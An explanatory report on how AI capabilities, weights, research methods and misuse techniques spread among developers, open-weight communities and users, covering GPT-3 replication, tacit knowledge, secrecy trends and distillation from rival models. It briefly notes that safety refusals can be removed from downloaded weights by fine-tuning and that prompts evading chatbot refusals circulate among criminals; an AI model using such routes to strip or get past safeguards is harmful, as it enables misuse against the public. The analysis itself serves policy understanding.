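# How capabilities and misuse techniques spread across AI developers and open communities

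## What spreads between AI developers and users, and the main terms

The diffusion of artificial intelligence is the spread of AI capabilities, methods and products to people and organisations that did not have them before. Training a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so few organisations can do it. Many more get part of the result by reading how a developer did it, downloading a finished model, paying for a service, or learning a trick from a stranger online. The word "spread" covers all of these, although what people gain from each is very different.

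### Weights, services and safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights (a large part of what papers call parameters) are the numbers that record those strengths. Training means adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The trained weights are files, and anyone who has them can run the model with ordinary software and enough hardware, without repeating the training. This is why so much of the debate about spread concerns weights.

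The size of the files in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, includes six models. The largest has 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The smallest, intended for phones, has about 1.1 billion weights and fills 2.2 gigabytes.

Compression makes a model fit on smaller hardware, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up 51.8 gibibytes at 16 bits and 28.8 at 8 bits, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000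 at 8 bits. A compressed model may perform somewhat worse than the original.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts the release of weights alone as an open release. People often call such models "open source", but this is mostly wrong because developers usually don't release the training data and training code. Open-weight models can also have licence conditions. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, but its licence requires a firm that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

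Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The service may be a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. In everyday speech, "closed" covers several of these levels, from a model that nobody outside the company has used to one that the public uses every day.

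Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Some providers let customers do this through the API. With open weights, anyone with the hardware can do it, but the largest models need a lot of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, about four times what it takes to load the model at 16 bits. Other techniques need less memory because they train far fewer weights. A derivative model is one made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, compression, merging or editing.

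Safeguards are measures that make a model or service refuse, detect or block harmful use. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. They build others into the service, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and account closures. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the service's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do about abuse: monitor usage, limit it, investigate, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. It notes that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot undo the release.

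### What spreads, and to whom

A capability is something a model can do, at some level of competence, such as finding a flaw in a program. The frontier is the highest level of a capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. A research method is a way of building or training models. An artifact is a product of AI development that one party can pass to another: weights, code, a dataset, or a written algorithm. A misuse method is a technique people can share for using AI to cause harm, such as a prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals or a procedure for running a scam with a chatbot.

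These four often spread together, but the arrival of one doesn't prove that the others have arrived. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, then trained its own weights on its own data, so it received a design from Alibaba but no model. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but first removed cybersecurity data from the training. Metro Libre reports that the public version solves 81% of the problems on one security test, against 90.5% for a version without that restriction. On those numbers, the release spread the artifact without a small part of the capability. A capability can also appear at a second company that received nothing from the first, because both had read the same earlier papers.

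Misuse methods are easier to share and use than the other things that spread. A prompt fits in a message, is free to copy, and works for people who don't know how models are trained, but it may stop working as soon as the provider updates its safeguards.

Who receives these things matters as much as what they are. Rival developers already have computing power and engineers, so they may lack only a method, or the knowledge that an approach works. Open-weight communities are the people who download models, compress, fine-tune or merge them, and post the results on sites such as Hugging Face. Few of them could train a large model from scratch, so they depend on weights trained by others. Users are the people who use finished models. A small share of them are criminals, who may find a working prompt more useful than any research paper. The groups overlap. For example, a company that fine-tunes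 a competitor's open weights is both a rival developer and a member of the open-weight community.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines diffusion more narrowly as "the spread of artifacts among different actors". An artifact may be a finished model, a dataset, a piece of software or an insight into how to design and train models. The definition suited the study because Cottier mainly wanted to know who could come to build or hold models like OpenAI's GPT-3. It leaves out misuse methods, since a prompt that circulates on a forum is not a product of AI research or development. It also leaves out mere access to a service, since the customer gets answers but not the model. A fraudster can therefore do damage with a paid account and a borrowed prompt without acquiring an artifact.

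An account that follows diffusion through to harm needs to define it broadly, as the spread of a capability, method or artifact to actors who did not have it before, by any route, including theft and leaks. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists both as possible mechanisms in its introduction, but Cottier leaves them out of the case studies because neither seemed to have played a part up to 2022.

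### Access, possession, adoption and effective use

"Having" something that spreads can mean four different things. Access means being able to send requests to a model and get answers. Possession means holding a copy of the weights, or of some other artifact, that no one else can switch off. Adoption is when a person or organisation starts using a technology in work or daily life. Effective use means getting the result one wanted without spending more money or effort than it was worth.

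Solaiman and colleagues make a related distinction using different terms. They argue that releasing a model makes it available, but that it becomes accessible only to those who can meet certain practical needs. They group these needs under resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and tools) and utility (whether the model suits the purpose, for example whether it handles the user's language). Their "access" means more than the ability to send a request, and is closer to effective use.

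Someone who downloads Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, can store it at home but can't run it at a useful speed, because the model would have to fit in the computer's working memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. AMD, the chip maker, puts the actual files at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a cheap external disk but far exceeds a home computer's memory. AMD ran the model on eight of its data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA's *kimi k3* instructions call for 32 of its H200 GPUs or 16 of the newer GB200. At the $32,000 or so that Solaiman and colleagues gave for an H200 in early 2025, 32 of them would cost about a million dollars, excluding servers. Even if the model were compressed further to 2 bits per parameter, the files would take up some 700 gigabytes, still too much for a home computer's memory.

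So this person has possession but, for now, none of the other three. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* (2026) expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale, which seems right. The owner of the files can still copy them to somebody who has a cluster, rent one by the hour, or wait for the cost of running the model to fall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. For most people, the open-weight models that matter are smaller ones that run on conventional servers. The same paper points out that countries and organisations without GPUs can download these.

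Tse and colleagues conclude from the hardware and expertise needed that the misuse risk of the very largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is hard to dispute if those actors have to buy the machines. Renting them for a day costs much less but takes almost as much skill, so in practice "well-resourced" may include a competent engineer who can pay the rental fee.

Some customers can use a strong model only through a service. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and put the weights online on 4 November. During the twelve days between, anyone who paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) could use the model's full capabilities, but no customer had a copy. Such customers can adopt the model and build products on it, but they can't keep it, look inside it, pass it on or use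 it unobserved, and the company can end their access at any time. Losing access through Moonshot mattered much less after 4 November, because other hosts could run the model too.

Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* (2026) argued that most consumers would not be able to experience K3's frontier capabilities despite the open weights. This is true only on their own machines, since they could use K3 through Moonshot's service without owning a GPU. Lack of hardware makes possessing the weights useless to them but does not prevent access to the model.

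Cottier compared running an open-weight model with using a hosted one. In 2022, producing 150 million words of English with BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, took roughly $240 of computing and three months' work by a very good computer science graduate. Producing the same amount with GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000 and took almost no skill. Those prices are long out of date, but the tradeoff is much the same today. A hosted service spares its customers the engineering, but the host can see what they do. People who want a result within a week will usually choose the service. Those who need to avoid being watched, including hospitals with confidential records as well as criminals, have a reason to do the engineering themselves.

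Adoption needs to be distinguished from effective use because the available numbers tend not to measure effective use. Downloads measure possession, and sign-ups measure access or at best adoption. A criminal may adopt a tool because others on a forum have done so, and gain nothing from it. Adoption of this kind would be social contagion, which is a different process from diffusion.

### The routes

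Several of the routes below look alike from outside because each ends with a second organisation having a comparable model. Replication is building what another developer has built, with the aim of matching it. Cottier used a stricter definition, counting a model as a replication only if its makers trained it from scratch on an identical design and its scores came within 2% of the original's. Incremental research is making a fairly small change to a known method and getting something as good or better. In multiple discovery, two parties reach the same result independently. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. A leak occurs when someone with legitimate access to the material releases it, on purpose or by accident, whereas theft is taking it without permission. One model can spread by several of these routes at once.

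| Route | What passes along it | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas, designs, settings, results | Computing power, data, engineers |
| Replication | A description of the original and a score to match | The full means to train a model |
| Incremental research | A known method, which the recipient then changes | The means to train, and a change that works |
| Multiple discovery | Nothing directly; both parties draw on shared earlier work | Everything, including the idea |
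| Distillation | A model's answers, as training data | A model to train, and enough access to collect the answers |
| Open release | Weights, sometimes with code and data | Hardware and skill to run them |
| Leak | Whatever got out: weights, code or know-how | A copy, hardware, and often the missing pieces |
| Theft | Whatever the thief could reach | Hardware, and software to run the model |
| Sharing among users | Prompts, guides, derivative models | A model on which the method still works, or hardware for the derivative |

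## How research methods pass from one developer to another

A developer that wants to match a rival's model but can't get the weights has to train its own. The main way to tell whether it did so through replication, incremental research or multiple discovery is to look at how it developed the new model.

Replication is the easiest to recognise. The team says what it is trying to match, copies the design down to the number of layers, and compares its scores with the original's. Incremental research normally cites the older work and makes a deliberate change, such as using a different model size or dataset. Multiple discovery has to be established with dates. A group that had the idea in its code or training logs before anyone published it can't have got it from the publication, though it may have heard a rumour. Outsiders seldom see such records, and a company has a strong incentive to claim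 that it had almost made the discovery itself.

A developer can think of a method independently and still learn its value from another developer's results. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Ben Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, months before OpenAI published GPT-3, but that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

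OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities traced how developers came to build or obtain it and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published, but didn't publish the paper on it until a year later, in December 2021. The first model roughly as good as GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could get was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3 and was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, a group Cottier estimated at hundreds to thousands of people.

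OPT-175B was the only successful replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate it, but its largest model had only 20 billion weights. The other organisations did incremental research, which by Cottier's count produced nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. Most organisations that could afford to replicate GPT-3 seem to have wanted to build something different.

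Cottier estimated what the original and the copy cost, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. The NVIDIA A100 that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Published findings and open-source software also made the job easier, but if the A100s were close to six times as efficient in practice, better methods can't have cut the cost of the final run by much.

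Computing power was the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a very wide interval of 3 to 81. A developer could trade one for the other to some extent. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years' experience of training billion-parameter models would have been enough, because they could afford to waste some runs.

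Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped developers up, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. The strongest rivals, Google and DeepMind, already had the engineers, data and machines, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. After GPT-3 demonstrated both, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

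Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and computing), it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either one. The 90% interval is 1 to 18 months. Cottier concludes that multiple discovery played no significant part, but the interval leaves more room for doubt, since it includes both a delay too short to matter much to rivals and one long enough that publication helped them greatly. One researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early, which is within the interval but well above the six-month estimate. Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's figures are uncertain by a factor of ten and that the cases are few and all of one kind.

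### Cascades and delays

OpenAI released neither GPT-3's weights nor the software that trained it. Other developers still got closer to reproducing it, because people kept publishing datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of methods that helped them do so. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of such components speeds up the spread of the closed model.

In September 2019, for example, NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, code for training large language models across many GPUs. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, all built on it. EleutherAI assembled a large text dataset called the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. EleutherAI also took its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the weights change) from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for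 its own, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. Each of these resources saved later developers some work, though none was enough on its own to reproduce GPT-3.

How much published code or settings help depends on the developer using them. Cottier estimates that the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, since Meta had more engineers who could write their own. The leading laboratories already had private code and would have gained even less. Cottier also roughly estimates that publishing every hyperparameter saves a replicator 8% of the computing (1% to 20%). Withholding code and settings therefore mainly slows smaller developers, and OpenAI would have had to hide the result itself to slow Google.

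Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes that both delays slowed diffusion significantly but did not estimate by how much. A delay can slow diffusion only until rivals find the result themselves. If rivals would have needed six months to do that for GPT-3, a four-month delay could have been effective throughout, but a nine-month delay would have had no effect after the sixth month.

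### Knowing that it can be done

Google and DeepMind's reaction to GPT-3 fits a pattern that Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). When one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others learn that it is possible and put their effort there. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's 1954 run, which other athletes soon matched.

One is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It far outperformed its competitors at CASP14, a blind test of such methods in 2020, and for months afterwards DeepMind published no full description. A mostly academic team set out to see whether outsiders could reach the same accuracy. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they knew from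 the conference:

- The system started from raw alignments of related protein sequences, where earlier methods had used statistics derived from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of its input.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
- It refined the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained the whole network as one piece, from the sequence to the final coordinates.

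The team tried many ways of combining these features. The best was its own design, which added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two. The team published this design, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper and about seven months after the conference. Reading the scores off a chart, Ho puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one. By Ho's account, RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing for training.

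By Cottier's definition this was incremental research, because the design differed from the original and scored well below it. It is also a poor test of how much it helps to know only that a method has succeeded, since the conference had given everyone an outline of how this one worked. The group had come second at CASP14 and still needed seven months with that outline, so a less expert team might have needed far longer. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may account for some of the remaining gap in score.

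Ho's other example is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and several developers followed within months, some using much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Ho also reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic must have already developed most of the method, which would make this closer to multiple discovery than to imitation. The lags also look shorter than they were, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

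### Know-how that papers leave out

Someone who knows that a thing works, and even has the plans, may still have most of the work left to do. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this from the history of the atomic bomb. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their newspaper article on the same research gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain (Mackenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). People pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Someone who has only the documents must rediscover it, so copying from documents should take about as long as inventing.

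The Soviet bomb is a fair test of this. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the 1995 article, describes how the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they compiled a working manual from memory, but the British copy still took five years. The British never found a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

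These durations overstate how long the design work took, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie accepts that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The theory fits hydrogen bombs less well, since three of the four countries that later went from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

Proof that a nuclear bomb was possible encouraged other countries to pursue one. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. Afterwards it turned a modest research project into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade France that a country of its size could build a bomb. Knowing what had worked also narrowed the search. The Soviet team concentrated on plutonium at first because the Americans had shown that a plutonium bomb worked,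 whereas the Americans had pursued several approaches at once. Later programmes still had to do most of the engineering themselves.

AI developers have their own tacit knowledge. Cottier judged that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with billion-parameter models to build something like GPT-3, including experience diagnosing problems in training runs. The comparison with bombs is imperfect, because a copied file of code works exactly as the original did, which is not true of a copied drawing. Once somebody has turned a skill into working software, everyone who downloads it needs less of that skill. MacKenzie discusses a similar shift in weapons work, where countries can now buy equipment that the first programmes had to invent. Iraq bought a great deal of it before 1991 but still lacked the skilled staff to finish a bomb. In a much milder case, Sid Black of EleutherAI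 told Cottier that Megatron-LM was really fast, but frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend.

### Leaks, job moves and secrecy

Rivals also learn things that a company would rather keep secret. The economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms for a study published in 1985. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Using that information takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study of the American economy, measured diffusion by citations and found typical lags between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI developers appear to be quicker than either study would suggest. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after reading about it, though OpenAI had published its method and most of Mansfield's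 firms presumably had not published theirs.

Tacit knowledge spreads when the people who have it change jobs. Epoch AI gives examples of moves from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral AI, and from universities to companies with far more computing power. Richer employers mostly pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for local prices. However, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford University's AI Index.

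It is hard to know how much a single recruit brings. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that very high salaries are based on a myth of the lone genius, when science is mostly done by teams. The British atomic bomb project partly supports this. Its Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components clearly but had only a sketchy idea of how to work plutonium. Still, a recruit who knows which approaches failed could save a new employer months of experiments.

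The courts have so far added little evidence. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Dagens' *Court throws out Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI*, xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal anything or that they used stolen secrets once there. xAI tried again with a claim about a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin permanently dismissed that claim in June because xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)).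 The case shows that staff moved, but not that OpenAI stole anything. It also does not show how much ordinary know-how the eight took with them. Such know-how is probably most of what passes between developers this way, and trade-secret law mostly does not cover it.

Companies can more easily control what they publish, and they now publish less. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the top three language-model developers would become more closed, and they have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Analytics Drift reports that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came without training code. By contrast, the developers of GPT-3 and every similar model that Cottier studied had published the architecture, training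 process and hyperparameters. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was responding to the decline in publishing by urging academics to publish more open research.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, another common measure, is only partly relevant here because it also covers matters such as usage policies and energy use, which would not help anyone build a model. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and some of the drop came from developers disclosing less about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but stopped in 2025.

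Developers may become more secretive. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including commercial incentives, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. Rivals who hear a boast don't learn the method, but they do learn that one exists, which was the main thing Google and DeepMind needed to know in 2020.

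### Whether copied methods can make up for a tenfold compute gap

All of this helps developers that are behind, and Ho's essay is about whether it helps them enough. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Poorer developers like these can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs, which Ho guesses could narrow the gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch AI points out that any of these matters in the race only if it helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

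Suppose what a developer can achieve depends on C × E, where C is its computing power and E is how much it gets out of each unit. If the leader has ten times the follower's computing power, the follower needs ten times the leader's E to match it. A method that both use multiplies both values of E by the same amount, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

Ho gives four reasons to doubt that spillovers (knowledge that passes to a competitor without payment) can do so much for the follower:

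1. They run both ways. Leaders read the academic literature, study open models and hire from poorer laboratories.
2. They are too small. In one economic study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology went with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market value.
3. They take time to use. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on.
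4. They don't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs.

Spillovers run both ways, but a follower that is behind in methods gains more from a free exchange because it has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it. This doesn't overturn Ho's conclusion, because even perfect copying would only raise the follower's E to the leader's level, and the tenfold difference in C would remain. Secrecy strengthens the conclusion, because American laboratories can use DeepSeek's published innovations while disclosing less and less of their own.

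The economic estimate is weak evidence because it relies on market value, which Ho says is not directly comparable to capability. The spending on experiments is better evidence, and it is what one would expect if much of the relevant knowledge is tacit. Cottier's rough figures also support this. OpenAI's total computing bill for GPT-3 was about four times the cost of the final run, and Meta's bill for its copy was still about three and a half times the cost of its final run. But neither comparison shows what MiniMax, Zhipu AI or Meta would have spent with nobody to copy.

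Ho's point about time has grown stronger since April. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it rises by about 40% during a three-month training run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be spending what the leader spent about 20 months earlier.

Most estimates of the capability lag are well under 20 months, so total spending can't fully explain it. Training on the leaders' outputs may account for some of the difference. Total budgets also overstate the disadvantage because they include the cost of serving customers, and Ho notes that developers of open models have not fallen as far behind in training compute.

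DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious counterexample, as it came close to o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Ho treats reasoning as a possible exception, a breakthrough so large that it briefly outweighed the usual advantages, and does not rule out another. A simpler explanation is that R1 came out months after o1, and reaching a level of capability usually takes fewer resources than the first developer needed. DeepSeek could therefore match what OpenAI had already released without matching what it was building next. Ho's argument mostly holds for who leads at the frontier, but it gives much less reason to expect that a capability, once demonstrated, will stay with the developers that have the most computing power.

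## Training a model on another model's answers

A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power can still pay to use the rival's best model, save the answers and train its own model on them. This is a form of distillation, in which the model that gives the answers is called the teacher and the model trained on them is called the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones, but disputes arise over distilling another developer's model.

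### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first collects prompts, which are questions and tasks in the areas where it wants its model to improve. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the fully open American model family Olmo, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is now often the hardest step. The most useful prompts come with a working environment, such as a software project, in which the student can later practise. Lambert puts a typical collection at around a million prompts.

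The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the steps it writes before the final answer are the most valuable part, because they show the student how to reach it. Closed services usually hide these steps. Lambert suggests in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

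The developer then filters the answers. It can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, run code, or have another model score an essay, and it discards whatever fails. It then fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. A longer stage of reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the student attempts tasks itself and gets a reward when it succeeds.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of training one model on another's answers. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

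Answers in public datasets have become much longer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Stanford Alpaca (2023) at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 per prompt, and most of the extra length is reasoning.

### Two training objectives

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks a token. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for a token v, given the prompt and the answer so far, and let q(v) be the student's.

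One objective is to match the teacher's probabilities. Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The other objective uses only y, the token that the teacher actually wrote:

L = −log q(y), added up over every token of the answer

The loss L falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each token in the teacher's answer, so training makes the student more likely to produce that answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the training text.

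Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.226. A developer who has only written answers sees "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once, but not the percentages themselves. Over many answers, L averages 0.551, which is D plus 0.325, a constant that depends only on the teacher. Both objectives therefore lead to the same ideal student, but written answers contain less information per token, so the developer needs more of them.

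If a developer filters out the teacher's wrong answers, the student learns to imitate the teacher only at its best. This is one way a student can overtake its teacher. Lambert's example is Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well.

An outside customer can usually use only the second objective, because closed services don't reveal all the probabilities that the first one needs. Some have shown only those of the few most likely tokens. The first objective also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, or some way to convert between their vocabularies. A company distilling its own model has neither problem, and anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can see all of its probabilities. "Distillation" originally meant only the first objective, but most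 people now use the word for both.

### What the student gains

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT this way were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They learned its confident, tidy style but not its accuracy. Starting from a bigger model helped a lot, while adding more imitation data barely helped. Imitation worked much better when the team trained a model for a single task.

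DeepSeek got far more out of distillation in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 as the teacher for several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Ho of Epoch AI collected the scores on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest; MATH, an easier set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each.

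| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token.)

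How much ability a small student model retains depends on the test. The smallest student retains most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of it on AIME, and on GPQA Diamond it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Ho writes in a footnote that this distillation used the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's own paper on R1 describes a simpler method, ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 written samples. If the paper is right, an outsider with good enough answers could have done the same. DeepSeek also found that distillation worked better than large-scale reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME, while the version trained by reinforcement learning without R1's answers scored 47.0%.

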